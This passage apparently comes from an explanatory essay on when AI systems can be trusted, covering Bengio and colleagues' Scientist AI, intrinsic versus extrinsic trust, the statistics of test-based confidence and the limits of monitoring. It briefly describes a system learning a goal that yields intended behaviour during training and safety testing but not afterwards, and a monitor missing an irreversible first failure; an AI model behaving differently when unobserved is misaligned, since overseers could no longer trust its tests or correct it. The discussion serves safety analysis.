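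As of the 2025 paper, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on small theories in particular fields. Bengio and colleagues leave open which language the theories should be written in, although the choice affects which theories count as simple. Someone could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. Bengio and colleagues propose further guardrails against this but say that technical measures would not be enough without laws and international agreements.

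### Trust through testing and monitoring

A patient can trust a doctor because of the doctor's reasoning or because of a long record of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic when it is based on a system's reasoning and extrinsic when it is based on the system's observed behaviour. Readable programs could support intrinsic trust if the user knows what good reasoning about the task looks like. Extrinsic trust doesn't depend on the system's design. It can come from expert opinion, test sets, or records of how the system performs in use.

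Test results justify trust in a system only if the test cases resemble the ones it will meet, conditions do not change much afterwards, and the score measures what the user cares about. If these conditions hold, a system that fails in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing all of 300 independent tests (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A user who sees 300 successes in a row can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

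That may be plenty for a flight assistant. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the user might need to show that the failure rate is below one in a million, which would take about three million tests without a failure. Testing is also less informative if a system behaves differently once it is in use. Bengio and colleagues describe how a system could learn a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training and safety testing but not afterwards.

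Arguments from a system's design are most useful for situations that testing has not covered. But they are only as reliable as their assumptions, and the Scientist AI's most important assumption, that the system will find the relevant theories, is hard to test. For most everyday uses, a record of performance on the task is better evidence than a Bayesian design or a resemblance to human thought.

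Monitoring can catch some of what both approaches miss. A monitor in the number game could compare the player's forecasts with the numbers that appeared, without knowing the true rule. It could detect that none of the ten was above 50 and refer the question about 72 to a person. This works only if the warning signs come before the harm. If a system's first serious mistake is irreversible, the monitor would have no earlier evidence to act on.
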